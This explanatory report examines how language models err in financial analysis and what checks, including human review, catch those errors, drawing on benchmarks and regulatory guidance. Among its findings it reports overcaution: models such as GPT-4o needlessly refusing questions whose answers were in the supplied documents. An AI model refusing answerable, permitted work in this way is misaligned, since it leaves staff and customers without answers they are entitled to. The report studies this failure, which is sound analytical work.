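# Human review and automated safeguards for language models in high-stakes financial analysis

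## Automated financial analysis and the checks that come before its use

Automated financial analysis uses software to read financial documents and data and produce figures, summaries or recommendations from them. Banks, asset managers and research firms increasingly do this with large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and generate new text in response to a request. These models write fluently about company accounts but make some errors, even when given the right document. Firms therefore check a model's output before basing any decision on it. Software performs most of these checks, and the slowest and most expensive check is having a person read and approve the output.

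### What the systems write, and who acts on it

The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) collects examples of automated financial analysis. The Board, which coordinates national financial authorities and international standard-setters, released the report for consultation in June 2026. In lending, banks use language models to extract figures from a borrower's financial documents and to write the narrative part of a credit memo, which a credit officer or committee uses to decide whether to lend. Investment firms produce portfolio reports automatically, analyse earnings calls, and give traders AI assistants that compare hedging strategies. One global bank built a system that drafts proposals for corporate clients from news, research reports and internal documents. Preparation time fell by about half, and the bank expected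 to extend the system to about 3,500 relationship managers.

Users ask financial AI systems for much more than numbers. NashNova Research's *AgenticFinBench* (2026) is a test set of 230 questions that real users put to these systems. It sorts the questions by what the user wants: general knowledge, data and calculation, screening, comparison, investment research, financial analysis, event analysis, and investment planning. Investment research is the largest group, at 27%. The questions are not a random sample of traffic, so the shares are only a rough guide to demand. Many of the questions have no single right answer, since two competent analysts could recommend different things. But the answers still contain many factual claims, and a reader can miss the false ones in a well-argued text. When the researchers added fact-checking to their scoring of the analysis, the leading system lost 7.58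 points out of 100 and dropped to fourth place.

How much an error matters depends on who uses the output next. In one of the Financial Stability Board's cases, a medium-sized regional bank built an assistant for the staff who approve loans to small businesses. It extracts the financial data, drafts the credit narrative and flags risks. A preliminary proposal used to take more than a day and now takes 15 minutes. The assistant reached "over 80%" accuracy in extracting data, and the approvers rated more than 70% of its text as valuable reference material. The Board does not say how the bank measured accuracy. If the bank measured the share of individual figures that were correct, nearly one in five could have been wrong. That is tolerable in a draft for an approver who has the borrower's accounts at hand, but it would be a serious problem for a lender that used the figures without reading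 them first.

### Retrieval, agents and claims

Most automated financial analysis systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up passages or data for a question and a model writes its answer from them. The model's training data alone may not be enough, because it stops at some date and may not include last quarter's accounts. The retrieved material may come from public filings, a firm's internal databases or a live data feed. Suppose an analyst asks for a company's operating margin, the share of revenue that remains after the costs of running the business. The software has already split the company's annual report into passages and indexed them. It searches the index, finds the income statement and passes it to the model with the question. The model divides operating income of $312 million by revenue of $2,400 million and reports a margin of 13.0%. If the search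 returns the wrong table, or the model uses a number from last year's column, the answer may be wrong but will look just as plausible.

An agent is a model that chooses and carries out several steps itself, such as searching, calling a data service and running a calculation. To compare a company's margin with those of four competitors over five years, an agent has to decide which filings it needs, fetch them, deal with a competitor that reports in another currency, and calculate 25 margins from 50 figures. A mistake in an early step carries into everything after it. The Financial Stability Board points out that working in several steps also makes agents harder to assess, because a firm needs to know whether each action was appropriate as well as whether the agent reached its goal. The log of those actions, usually called the trace, is the main evidence for this assessment.

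Checkers test an answer one claim at a time. A claim is a statement that can be tested by itself. The short answer about the operating margin contains three claims if the model shows its working: the revenue, the operating income and the margin. A credit memo can contain hundreds. A claim is grounded when the material that the system retrieved or computed supports it, but a grounded claim can still be false. If a data service returns a wrong revenue figure and the agent repeats it, *AgenticFinBench* counts the claim as grounded because the error came from the source and not from the model, even though a bank that lends on the figure would still be relying on a wrong number.

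### What makes a use high-stakes

A use is high-stakes when a wrong output could cause a serious loss before anyone can stop it. It matters how large the loss is, whether anyone can undo it, and who bears it, since a firm has less reason to guard against harm to its customers. An error is also far more dangerous when nobody checks the output before a person or another program acts on it.

Suppose that, in the margin example, the model takes operating income from the previous year's column, $288 million, and writes 12.0% instead of 13.0%. If the figure appears in an analyst's internal draft, a colleague notices that it disagrees with an earlier note and corrects it in perhaps ten minutes. If it goes straight into a lending rule that turns down any company with a margin below 12.5%, the company does not get its loan and may never learn that the reason was a misread column. An error in the other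 direction hurts the bank, which lends to a company it would have refused and discovers the mistake only after paying out the money.

The Financial Stability Board distinguishes the materiality of an AI use from its risk. Materiality is how much the use matters to the firm's viability, critical operations and legal obligations. (In accounting, the word refers to whether an error would matter to a reasonable investor.) Risk refers to the features of a use that could cause harm to the firm or its customers. An agent that performs a trivial task can still be a high risk if it has access to sensitive data. The Board's list of features that affect risk includes how much people rely on the output and how feasible human oversight is. These features seem a better guide to the checks needed than the type of document, because the same figure can appear in a draft and in a lending decision.

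Even an internal draft can need careful checking, because once a number appears in a document that colleagues pass around, the next reader will tend to assume that somebody has checked it. In one of the Board's examples, a firm uses a language model to summarise documents, evaluate prospectuses and draft outlines of public financial statements. Staff compared the output with the underlying documents, specialists tested it on technical topics, and the firm ran the same queries hours or days apart to see whether the answers stayed similar. The firm kept the system on the condition that a person reviews all output for accuracy before it circulates, even internally. According to the Board, firms often start with non-critical work and move to critical operations as they gain confidence, and it wants them to reassess materiality when they do.

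### The checks in the order an output meets them

A sensible system starts with the checks that need the fewest resources, which leaves less work for the others. Not every firm has all four of the checks below.

The first checks are deterministic, meaning that they apply a fixed rule or calculation and give the same result every time. They can redo the division, test whether the parts of a balance sheet add up, or reject a margin above 100%. They cost almost nothing to run, so a firm can use them on every output. However, they catch only errors that someone has written a rule for. A recalculation would pass the mistaken margin of 12.0%, because 288 divided by 2,400 is 12.0%.

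The second check is a verifier model, which judges whether a claim's source supports it. Given the income statement and the claim that this year's operating income was $288 million, a good verifier should detect that the figure is listed under a different year. *AgenticFinBench* audits answers after the fact, but its method shows how such a check can work. The auditor first looks for support in the agent's trace, where tool outputs, retrieved text and calculations count as evidence but the agent's own reasoning does not. It then judges whether the claim is true, using outside sources or new calculations where the evidence is thin or conflicting. A claim counts as a hallucination only if the trace does not support it and other evidence contradicts it. If the auditor finds too little evidence either way, the claim stays unverified. A firm has to decide how to handle unverified claims, because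 if it holds them all back, staff will spend much of their time reviewing statements that are mostly fine.

The next check is a confidence threshold. The system scores each answer, for instance by how often the model gives the same answer when it tries again, and releases those that score above a set level. A person reviews the rest. Coverage is the share of answers released without human review. At 90% coverage, a firm that produces 1,000 answers a day has 100 to review. Whether the wrong answers are among those 100 depends on how well the score tracks accuracy.

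The last check is a person, who has one of two main roles. Human-in-the-loop means that a person approves each output before anyone uses it. The Financial Stability Board thinks this may suit decisions where accuracy matters more than speed, such as approving a health insurance claim. Human-on-the-loop means that a person monitors the system and can step in, but does not approve each output. The Board gives a low confidence score as one example of a reason to step in. A confidence threshold therefore changes the person's role, because nobody approves the outputs that score above it. People will still easily describe such a system as having a human in the loop, since staff approve the rest.

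What the person approves also matters. In another of the Board's cases, a large bank's agent looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules to detect them, and the bank's fraud analysts approve every rule before it takes effect. The analysts approve rules rather than individual verdicts because the bank handles millions of payments a day, too many for them to check one by one. In financial analysis, a person could similarly approve a template for extracting figures, and the extracted figures would then go through without individual approval.

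An error in the source data can pass the first three checks. If the data provider has the wrong revenue, the division is still correct, the source still supports the claim, and nothing leads the model to give it a low score. A second data source might expose the mistake, or a person who knows the company might notice that the number is odd. Catching such errors is probably the best argument for keeping a human reviewer.

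### Leaving out the person

The argument against human review is that it takes time. An insurer in the Financial Stability Board's report receives about 4,000 requests a month for a preliminary underwriting assessment. Each assessment used to take one to three business days. Software now drafts it in about 45 seconds, and an underwriter reviews it. If each review took ten minutes, a modest assumption, the reviews would take about 670 hours a month. Review would then limit how quickly the insurer could complete assessments, and faster drafting would make little difference.

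Regulators do not treat a human reviewer as sufficient or require one everywhere. *AI regulation in financial services FCA developments and emerging enforcement risks* (Regulation Tomorrow, 2025) reports that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority concluded in May 2025, based on two pilot projects with consumer services, that checking the output of language models takes both human judgement and automated tools. A year later, Alexander's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board put more weight on overall accountability. The Board's June draft lists the belief that human involvement ensures effective oversight as a common misconception about AI. A law firm's article on Mondaq also warns that a human in the loop will not fix a badly designed system, but adds that human judgement plays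 a part in most of the extra safeguards that financial firms described in a 2025 industry survey.

The Board published its final guidance in October 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), the guidance asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and to oversee higher-risk uses more closely. The Board also dropped its earlier advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees", saying that agents "do not reason like humans". The guidance is voluntary. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) summarises its principle as supervision in proportion to the risk, complexity and autonomy of each use. Setting a trigger implies that some actions will go ahead without approval, and firms still have to decide where to set it.

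So the question is what a firm must show before it can leave out one of these checks, above all the person. A little arithmetic makes it more exact. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are still wrong when they reach the reviewer, *r* the share of those that the reviewer catches, *L* the average loss when a wrong output goes into use, and *c* the cost of one review. On average, the review is worth its cost when

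*e* × *r* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose 2% of outputs are wrong when they reach a reviewer, the reviewer catches 60% of those, and each review costs $40. If a wrong output costs the firm $50,000, a review saves $600 on average, well above its cost. If a wrong output costs only $500 because someone will correct the draft later, a review saves $6 on average, and the firm could drop it.

This calculation is crude. An average hides the rare, very large loss, which worries lenders most. The firm's estimate of *L* will leave out what a wrongly refused borrower loses unless someone insists on including it. Errors also come in batches, since a single misread table layout can put the same mistake into a hundred memos on one day. A careless reviewer has a low *r*, which makes the review look like a waste of money when it may be better to improve it. The firm may also not know *r*, because its records show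 what reviewers changed but not the errors they missed. To measure *r*, someone has to check a sample of approved outputs a second time, or plant known errors and count how many the reviewers catch.

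## Where errors enter a retrieval-based financial answer

An error can enter a financial answer at any step between the original filing and the finished sentence. A user might ask how much operating margin changed from last year at the company in the earlier example. This year the company had operating income of $312 million on revenue of $2,400 million, a margin of 13.0%. Last year it had $288 million on $2,304 million, or 12.5%. To answer correctly that the margin rose by 0.5 percentage points, a system has to find four figures, divide twice and subtract once.

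### From the filing to the passage

Software first splits each filing into passages, often a few hundred words long. If the split falls just below the heading of the income statement, the years and the words "in millions" end up in one passage and the figures in the next. A model that receives only the figures gets 312 beside 288, without the year for either. If it matches them to the wrong years, it reports a fall of 0.5 points.

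In *RIT-RAG*, Pulivarthi, Biswal and colleagues (2026) came across the effect of passage boundaries while testing search methods on 150 questions about US company filings. They used a different model to identify each filing's sections, which moved the boundaries. A standard search agent that made no other use of the sections then answered 2.7 to 4.7 percentage points more of the questions correctly, depending on the model that wrote the answers. That is only four to seven questions, so chance may explain part of the gain.

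The search then has to find the right document. Companies reuse headings and whole paragraphs from one year to the next, so last year's annual report looks much like this year's. If last year's report compares a margin of 12.5% with 14.0% the year before, a model that reads it will report a fall of 1.5 points, using genuine figures from the wrong year. Some systems cannot recover from this mistake because they pick one document at the start and read nothing else. One such method, PageIndex, answered 67% to 75% of questions correctly in tests by Pulivarthi and colleagues. Their method, which shows the model the relevant headings from several filings before it reads any of them and lets it search again, answered 84% to 85% correctly.

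A search of the right report can still return the wrong page. The income statement gives revenue and operating income but may never use the term "operating margin". Management's commentary uses the term often, so a search for it tends to favour the commentary. If the page it returns is about the company's largest division, the model may present the division's margin as the company's.

Retrieval may find the right page but pass only part of it to the model. If the task is to calculate operating margin and the passage stops at gross profit, a few lines above operating income, a reliable model will reply that it cannot answer. A less reliable one may divide gross profit by revenue and report a margin that is far too high.

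### From the passage to the sentence

The next step is reading the table. In a scanned report, text recognition can turn 312 into 372, which raises the margin to 15.5%. Scanning introduced such errors into the dense tables of *LEDGER* (2026), a research collection of 4,999 annual reports.

The model also has to choose the right figures from the table, and it can go wrong on the period, the unit, the entity or the definition:

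- **Period.** One retailer calls the year that ended in January 2026 fiscal 2025, and another calls it fiscal 2026. A model that assumes the wrong convention will compare the wrong pair of years.
- **Unit.** A table in thousands shows operating income as 312,000. A model that takes this for millions will report $312 billion. The margin still comes out at 13.0% if revenue comes from the same table, because the two errors cancel out, so a check on the margin alone would pass.
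- **Entity.** The largest division earned $180 million on revenue of $1,200 million. Its margin of 15.0% is correct but does not answer the question.
- **Definition.** Companies often publish an adjusted profit that leaves out costs they consider unusual. If this company adds back $36 million of restructuring costs, its adjusted margin is 14.5%. Set against last year's reported 12.5%, that looks like a rise of 2.0 points.

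Restatements cause a subtler problem of definition. Suppose the company changed how it classifies some costs and, in this year's report, revised last year's operating income from $288 million to $276 million. On the new basis, the margin rose by 1.0 point. A system that takes each year's figure from that year's own report will answer 0.5 points, because it compares two figures that the company calculated differently.

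Calculation can go wrong even when all four inputs are right. A margin that goes from 12.5% to 13.0% has risen by 0.5 percentage points but by 4% of its earlier value, and a model may give either number when asked for "the change". If it rounds both margins to whole numbers first, it finds no change. *FinSAgent* (2026), a system that improved the search stage, made about 26 errors on one test of questions about filings. About 15% of these, or only about four answers, were errors of numerical precision, such as rounding. The competing systems had none in that category, probably because their answers failed for other reasons first.

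Finally, errors can enter when the model puts the result into words. It may correctly report that margins rose 0.5 points but add that this was "thanks to lower freight costs", although no document mentions freight. A reader who confirms the number may well trust the explanation too.

### FinanceBench and the 81% failure rate

Several studies in this area use the same set of questions, *FinanceBench*. Islam, Kannappan and colleagues (2023) wrote its 10,231 questions about US-listed companies, each with an answer and the evidence for it. They tested 16 combinations of model and set-up on 150 of the questions and marked all 2,400 answers by hand. In their best-known result, GPT-4-Turbo, a leading OpenAI model at the time, "incorrectly answered or refused to answer 81% of questions" when used with a retrieval system.

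Most of that 81% was refusal. Islam and colleagues tried GPT-4-Turbo with several ways of supplying the evidence and counted wrong answers separately from refusals:

| How GPT-4-Turbo got its evidence | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search across all filings | 29 | 20 | 101 |
| Search within the right filing | 75 | 17 | 58 |
| Whole filing in the prompt, cut if too long | 118 | 26 | 6 |
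| Exact evidence pages supplied | 128 | 22 | 0 |

When the model searched across all filings, 101 of its 121 failures were refusals. Better access to the evidence turned nearly all the refusals into right answers but barely changed the number of wrong answers. The share of attempted answers that were wrong fell from 41% in the first set-up to 15% in the last. But a firm that improved its search in this way would still have had about as many wrong answers to catch, among four times as many right ones.

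How often a system refuses also depends on the model. Llama2, an open model from Meta, also answered 29 questions correctly when searching across all filings, but it gave 104 wrong answers and refused only 17 times. The two systems have the same accuracy, 19%, but they are very different for a bank because a refusal takes some of an analyst's time, while a wrong answer may end up in a credit memo.

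When given the whole filing, GPT-4-Turbo answered nearly 80% of questions correctly if the question came after the filing, but 25% if it came before. Islam and colleagues suggest that the model lost track of the question after so much text.

*AgenticRAG*, a Microsoft study by Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026), let a model search repeatedly, look for terms inside a document and open it at a chosen line. With GPT-5-mini, this system answered 92% of the FinanceBench questions correctly. The same model got 94% when given the evidence pages, so imperfect search lowered its accuracy by only about two percentage points. Conventional retrieval, with a single search, got 24%.

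Pulivarthi and colleagues report lower scores for repeated search, between 74% and 76% for the standard agent. Their system had to search 364 filings, compared with 84 in the Microsoft study, so it had more near-identical pages to confuse. The two teams also used different search software, so the number of filings may not explain the whole gap. Neither team tested the strongest models of 2026. Newer models may have seen some of the answers in training, however, because the 150 questions have been public since 2023.

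### Losses at the document, the page and the passage

A score for final answers does not show which step failed, so Kobeissi and Langlais (2026), in *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering*, measured the search itself. They had each search method return five passages for each of the 150 FinanceBench questions. They recorded how often at least one passage came from the right filing and what share of the evidence pages the passages covered. They also measured how much the passages' wording overlapped with the evidence.

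The best combination of standard methods found the right filing for 93% of questions but only 46% of the evidence pages. A simple keyword search found 32% and 7%, respectively. Even when restricted to the right filing, the search found only 60% of the evidence pages, so most of the missed pages were lost in the search within the filing. A firm that tests only whether its system finds the right document would not detect this problem.

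Kobeissi and Langlais narrowed the gap by training a model to rank pages before the system chooses passages. The model found 55% of the evidence pages overall. On questions about financial metrics it found 81%, compared with 68% for the standard method when it was given the right filing. The restricted search therefore shows the best that one general-purpose search model could do, not the limit for all search models. On transcripts of earnings calls, the trained model found only 10% of the evidence pages, while the standard combination found 36%. Only 14 questions involved these transcripts, but the result is a reason to test a search tool on every type of document it will be used to search.

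Answers improved as the search improved. On the 50 metrics questions, the system gave a matching number 12% of the time with the best standard search, 26% with the search restricted to the right filing and 34% with it restricted to the right pages. These rates are all low because a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, wrote the answers. GPT-5-mini scored 94% when given the evidence pages, which suggests that newer models read a page far better, although that test covered all 150 questions and was marked differently.

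An agent can make up for a poor search by searching again, but much of what it reads may be irrelevant. In tests by Pulivarthi and colleagues, a single search found 35% of the evidence and repeated searching found 71%, but only 11.5% of what the agent read was relevant. The rest included many passages that resembled the evidence, such as the same table from another year, and the model could take a wrong number from any of them.

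### Questions that span companies and years

Each FinanceBench question covers one company, while analysts often compare several. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 7,500 questions drawn from 2,472 filings by 43 companies. A third of the questions concern a single passage, a third compare companies, and a third follow one company over several years. A language model drafted the questions, other checks removed faulty ones, and people reviewed the rest. The researchers tested 17 models, both with the right passages supplied and with passages found by a search.

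Comparisons are hard for the search because they need 5.6 passages on average. If a search finds any given passage 90% of the time and its misses are independent, it will find all of six passages only 53% of the time. The real searches did worse. On 57.6% of the questions about several companies, the search found no evidence for at least one of them. Many models made the comparison anyway.

With its best search method for each type, GPT-5 gave fully correct answers to 26% of the single-passage questions, 11% of the comparisons and 19% of the questions about change over time. Supplying the right passages raised this to 43% or 44% for each type. Human experts scored 92%, 83% and 86%. An accurate answer that left out something important did not count as correct, so the share of answers with factual errors is probably a better guide to the danger. For GPT-5 with the right passages, that share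 was 15% on single passages, 29% on comparisons and 24% on change over time. Newer models would presumably score better, but the overall pattern is likely to hold for longer than these exact figures.

In one failure that Jiang and colleagues describe, a model comparing the finances of two companies attributed one company's improvement in liquidity to the other and mixed 2021 data into an analysis of 2020. In another, a model correctly recalled two revenue shares, 70% for 2022 and 65% for 2023, but swapped the years and so reported a rise instead of a fall.

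A good result on simple questions did not predict a good result on comparisons. Fin-R1, a model trained for finance, had the best score of the 17 models on single passages, at 57%, but got only 3% of the comparisons right. A firm that tested models on one document at a time could easily choose the wrong one.

The best search method also varied. For questions about change over time, keyword search found evidence from the right year in 94% of cases. Search by meaning, which matches passages with similar content even if the words differ, did so in 75%. For questions about several companies, search by meaning was more than twice as likely as keyword search to find evidence on more than one of them. Kobeissi and Langlais found search by meaning far better on FinanceBench, but they used a different search model and different questions. A firm probably has to compare the methods on its own documents.

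### Why the right page is not enough

Some errors would remain even if search were perfect. When given the evidence pages, GPT-4-Turbo got 22 of 150 questions wrong and GPT-5-mini missed 6%. Models also make errors on older tests that supply a short table and some text, with no need to search. *FINESSE-Bench* (2026) reports that recent models score 80% to 83% on FinQA and 94% to 96% on TAT-QA, two of these tests. Some of the shortfall may come from the reference answers. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that a few of theirs are open to dispute, because the right answer can depend on an analyst's assumptions.

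Much of the remaining error comes from how financial pages present numbers. An income statement may hold dozens of numbers, and answering the margin question requires four of them. A number's meaning depends on its row label, its column heading and a note about units, which may be at the top of the table or on another page.

*Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) tested ten small open models on finding financial figures. Each model received three pages, normally including the one with the answer, and had to give a figure and quote the line it came from. The models gave 944 wrong answers that were backed by a genuine quotation containing the number. In 57% of these the scale or unit was wrong, in 30% the model took another period or column from the right line, and in the remaining 13% it used the wrong item. When asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives for the first nine months of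 2025, one model quoted the correct line, which holds four figures, but chose −2,874 instead of 3,145. The models gave the right figure with valid evidence for 79% of the questions about the current period in the main statements, but for only 46% of those about segments.

Larger models make similar mistakes, though less often. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with 540 questions about US filings. They checked whether each number matched its source and, separately, whether it referred to what the agent said it did. Of the claims that failed any check, 68% to 82% had a number that matched its source but referred to something other than what the agent claimed. This includes correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. Without those cases, the share was 54% to 72%.

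Their examples include errors in most of the choices that the margin question involves. GPT-6 Astra gave the investment group Point72's holding in a video game company as 256 shares, which was the holding of one member firm. The whole group held 2,854,645. Claude Opus 5.5 gave one category of Exxon Mobil's short-term debt as the total. It also treated dollar figures in a pay table as thousands, turning $542 into $0.54 million. The DeepSeek agent gave a Microsoft debt figure from a first-quarter report as the year-end figure.

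Sometimes a document does not contain the information needed to interpret its numbers. Large US investment managers report the value of their holdings on Form 13F, in thousands of dollars before 3 January 2023 and in dollars since then. A model that does not account for this change can retrieve the right row of the right filing and still be wrong by a factor of 1,000. Some firms avoid part of this problem by giving the model a database in which each figure is labeled with its period and unit. In *FinRetrieval* (2026), one model answered 90.8% of questions correctly with such data tools and 19.8% with web search alone.

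## How often errors remain

The residual error rate is the share of a system's outputs that are still wrong after retrieval and any checks. Published rates for financial systems run from 0.03% to more than 40%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers counted. Some counted single claims and others whole answers. Some counted only statements they could show to be false, while others marked down any answer that left out something an analyst would expect.

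### Hallucinations in current systems

The most detailed recent figures come from *AgenticFinBench* (November 2026), which tested 18 systems on 230 questions, 189 in Chinese and 41 in English. Each system paired a model, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, with a harness, the software that runs the model, supplies its tools and controls what text it sees. The 4,140 answers contained about 233,000 claims, not counting forecasts, opinions and recommendations. An auditing agent checked every claim in the two steps described earlier.

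Claims were counted as hallucinations if they had no support in the system's log and other evidence contradicted them. For example, a system built on the model Kimi K3 wrote that shares in the toy maker Pop Mart had risen 16.6% since the start of the year. It had retrieved a broker's report that they were down 18%, and the latest price implied a fall of about 17%.

By this definition, 0.03% to 2.38% of claims were hallucinations, depending on the system, and 0.9% to 47.0% of answers contained at least one. GPT-6 Astra did best, with two hallucinations among 7,380 claims. Seed-2.1-pro had the highest share of affected answers, although its answers were not especially long, averaging 49 claims.

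The systems hallucinated more often on harder questions. The researchers sorted the questions into four levels, from looking up a single fact to building a valuation or an investment plan. Averaged over the 18 systems, the share of answers with a hallucination rose from 12.2% at the lowest level to 19.6% at the highest. The lowest level has only ten questions, but 16 of the 18 systems also did worse on the upper two levels together than on the lower two. Of the question types, comparisons between securities had the highest rate, at 22.5%. In Fin-RATE, models also had the most trouble with comparisons across companies.

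The harness made a large difference too. The researchers ran three models in each of three harnesses, called Codex CLI, Pi and DSH. The table gives the share of answers with at least one hallucination:

| Model | Codex CLI | Pi | DSH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.0% | 2.6% | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13.5% | 10.9% | 21.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 13.0% | 41.7% | 31.3% |

The Pi harness had the lowest error rate with two of the models and the highest with the third, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Length is part of the reason, since DeepSeek wrote 127 claims per answer in Pi and 70 in Codex CLI. But its error rate per claim was also more than twice as high in Pi, at 0.62% compared with 0.26%. The harnesses differed in their instructions and tools, so the table cannot show which feature mattered. Because error rates varied this much, a firm cannot assume that a model's error rate in one harness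 will hold in another.

TidalWave and Columbia University's *TidalWave Benchmark Technical Report* (2026) tested Claude 4.5 on 90 questions of the kind that mortgage loan officers ask. The model scored 71.4 by itself and 84.2 inside TidalWave's product. Wrong and missing content both lower the score. TidalWave sells the product and helped to create the questions, so a neutral test might show a smaller gain.

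### What the hallucination count leaves out

*AgenticFinBench* defines hallucination narrowly. Counting every claim that had no support in the model's log would have raised GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate from 0.03% to 16%. Nearly 15% of its claims were true but unsupported, including a definition of the cost of capital that it wrote without looking it up.

The narrow definition is the better measure of how often a system invents something false. But a bank that has to show where each figure came from also needs to know how often the system makes true claims without a source. In the comparison of three models in three harnesses, the harness explained 28.6% of the variation in the share of such claims, and the model explained 8.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 made no recorded tool call on 56.5% of the questions in Codex CLI and 5.7% in Pi.

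The count leaves out several kinds of error, including mistakes that a system repeats from its source. For example, one system was asked about a chapter of *The Intelligent Investor*, a classic book on investing, and wrote that inflation had averaged roughly 3% from 1915 to 1970. The book gives about 2.5%, but the system had taken its figure from somebody's reading notes. The auditor found 231 such claims across the 18 systems, compared with about 1,270 hallucinations. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, produced 40 such claims and about 51 hallucinations, so counting the repeated mistakes would nearly double its rate.

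The auditor also could not settle every claim. For example, one answer gave a yield of 5% to 5.5% for prime property at a time of high interest rates. The evidence mostly pointed to higher yields, but some deals were near 5%, so the auditor left the claim unverified. The share of claims left unsupported and unverified ranged from 0.7% to 26% across systems, and was 1.36% for GPT-6 Astra. If all of those claims were false, GPT-6 Astra's true rate of false claims would be about fifty times the published one.

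The auditor also makes mistakes. Senior financial experts reviewed a sample of its verdicts and agreed with 92.3% of them on whether the log supported a claim, and with 91.6% on whether an unsupported claim was true. The experts agreed with each other about as often, so the auditor seems to be about as good as a person at this. But it is still too imprecise to measure rates far below 1% reliably. GPT-6 Astra made about 1,190 unsupported claims, and if the auditor wrongly cleared just 1% of them, the model had 14 hallucinations rather than two. The difference between 0.03% and 0.09% of claims may therefore not be real, though the difference between 0.03% and 2% surely is.

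### Whole answers with something wrong or missing

An answer can also be wrong even when every figure in it is real. In one test question from Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026), a model had to say whether the health insurer Centene owed its customers a rebate for 2020. US insurers owe a rebate when their medical costs fall below a set share of premiums, either 80% or 85%. Centene's medical costs were 86.2% of premiums, so on its consolidated figures it owed nothing. A model that divided the same costs by premium and service revenue combined would get 83.1% and could conclude that Centene owed a rebate.

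Vals AI, a company that tests models, reports results on 450 private questions like this one, pitched at the level of an investment bank's second- or third-year analyst. Three language models mark each answer against a list of checks. If an answer fails a check on an especially important fact, the whole answer scores zero. Other answers can earn partial credit, and the best system scored 65.40% in October 2026. When only answers that passed every check earned credit, the best score was 55.79%. So even the best system failed at least one check in 44% of its answers, though some of those failures were missing details or imprecise rounding.

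These results suggest that a model that rarely invents facts can still leave things out, choose the wrong definition or make a calculation error. GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had nearly equal scores with partial credit, at 53.54% and 53.48%. But in the hallucination audit, 0.9% of GPT-6 Astra's answers contained a hallucination, compared with 13% or more of DeepSeek's in every harness. The two tests used different questions and harnesses, so the comparison is loose.

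Scores depended more on the type of task than on which of the leading models was used. The best score was 84.8% on analysing earnings, 52.0% on comparing the valuations of similar companies and 34.5% on financial modelling. The overall scores of the top 20 models were less than ten points apart. An average score for "financial analysis" would therefore be of little use to a firm that wants a model for only one of these tasks.

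Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* shows Claude Fable 5.2 leading a revised version of the test with 69.47% as of 19 November 2026. The revision may explain all of the apparent four-point gain over three weeks, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.59% on the old version and 67.85% on the new one.

Longer projects leave more room for such failures. *DeepFinance* (Sonwalkar, 2026) tested 22 set-ups on 21 private equity and investment banking tasks that take a professional 27 hours on average. Experts wrote about 84 criteria for each task. The best set-up, which used GPT-6 Astra, met 57.6% of them, leaving about 36 unmet per task. Models often calculated correctly from the wrong inputs. They also found evidence that should have changed the decision but did not act on it, and checking claims one by one would not catch that failure.

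### Errors in a live service

Test questions may not resemble the questions a system receives in daily use, and few firms publish their own error rates. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is an exception, with figures from a Korean financial chatbot that answers from retrieved documents.

Human assessors read 2,265 of the chatbot's answers and flagged 960 of them, or 42%, as errors. These included answers that needed trimming, answers from outdated documents and poor responses to users who tried to manipulate the chatbot. The team then examined 434 of the flagged answers in detail and confirmed 224, or 51.6%, as hallucinations. If the same share holds for all 960, there were about 495 hallucinations, or 21.9% of all answers.

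This estimate depends on the 434 answers being typical of the 960, and Cho and colleagues do not say how they chose them. If they chose at random, sampling error would move the estimate only between about 20% and 23%. If they began with the most suspicious answers, the remaining 526 would contain fewer hallucinations. The overall rate would be 9.9% if none of the 526 were hallucinations and 33.1% if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but this range is much wider than the range from sampling error alone.

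The estimate also assumes that the 1,305 answers nobody flagged contained no hallucinations. Plausible invented details are easy to overlook, so this assumption is probably too optimistic. If 5% of the unflagged answers contained a hallucination, the overall rate would be 24.8%.

What counts as a hallucination matters at least as much. In this study, the word covers any failure to stick to the retrieved documents or to answer the question from them. The 224 confirmed cases were:

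| Type of failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| Added details or opinions that the documents did not support | 82 |
| Answered although the documents did not contain the answer | 65 |
| Contradicted the documents or the earlier conversation | 45 |
| Did not address the question | 21 |
| Refused although the documents contained the answer | 11 |

An unsupported detail may still be true, and a needless refusal contains no false statement. Only the 45 contradictions clearly conflict with the evidence, and 22 of those were wrong numbers. By the same extrapolation, about 4.4% of all answers would contain a contradiction. However, the 21.9% leaves out some errors that customers would care about, because the assessors put answers from outdated documents in a separate category. For example, a chatbot might give a customer last year's interest rate by accurately quoting an old document.

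Cho and colleagues also gave the passages for 404 questions directly to two older models. GPT-4o gave contradictory, unsupported or irrelevant answers 3.5% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 5.2% of the time. By the same extrapolation as before, these three types of failure affected about 14.5% of answers in the live service. Differences in the models, questions and marking may all have contributed to the gap, but it is still a good reason not to assume that an error rate from a controlled test will hold in use.

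GPT-4o wrongly refused to answer 186 of the 404 questions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly refused only three. GPT-4o would therefore leave far more work to a firm's staff.

### From single claims to whole answers

A small claim-level rate can produce a large response-level rate because an answer contains many claims. Suppose that each claim has the same probability *p* of being wrong and that one error makes no other error more or less likely. A claim is then right with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* claims in an answer are right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability that the answer contains at least one error is therefore

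1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 0.5% of claims are wrong and an answer has 60 claims, the probability that all of them are right is 0.995 multiplied by itself 60 times, or about 74%. So about 26% of answers contain an error. The table shows how quickly the share of affected answers grows with length:

| Share of claims that are wrong | Answers with 10 claims | Answers with 60 claims | Answers with 300 claims |
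|---|---|---|---|
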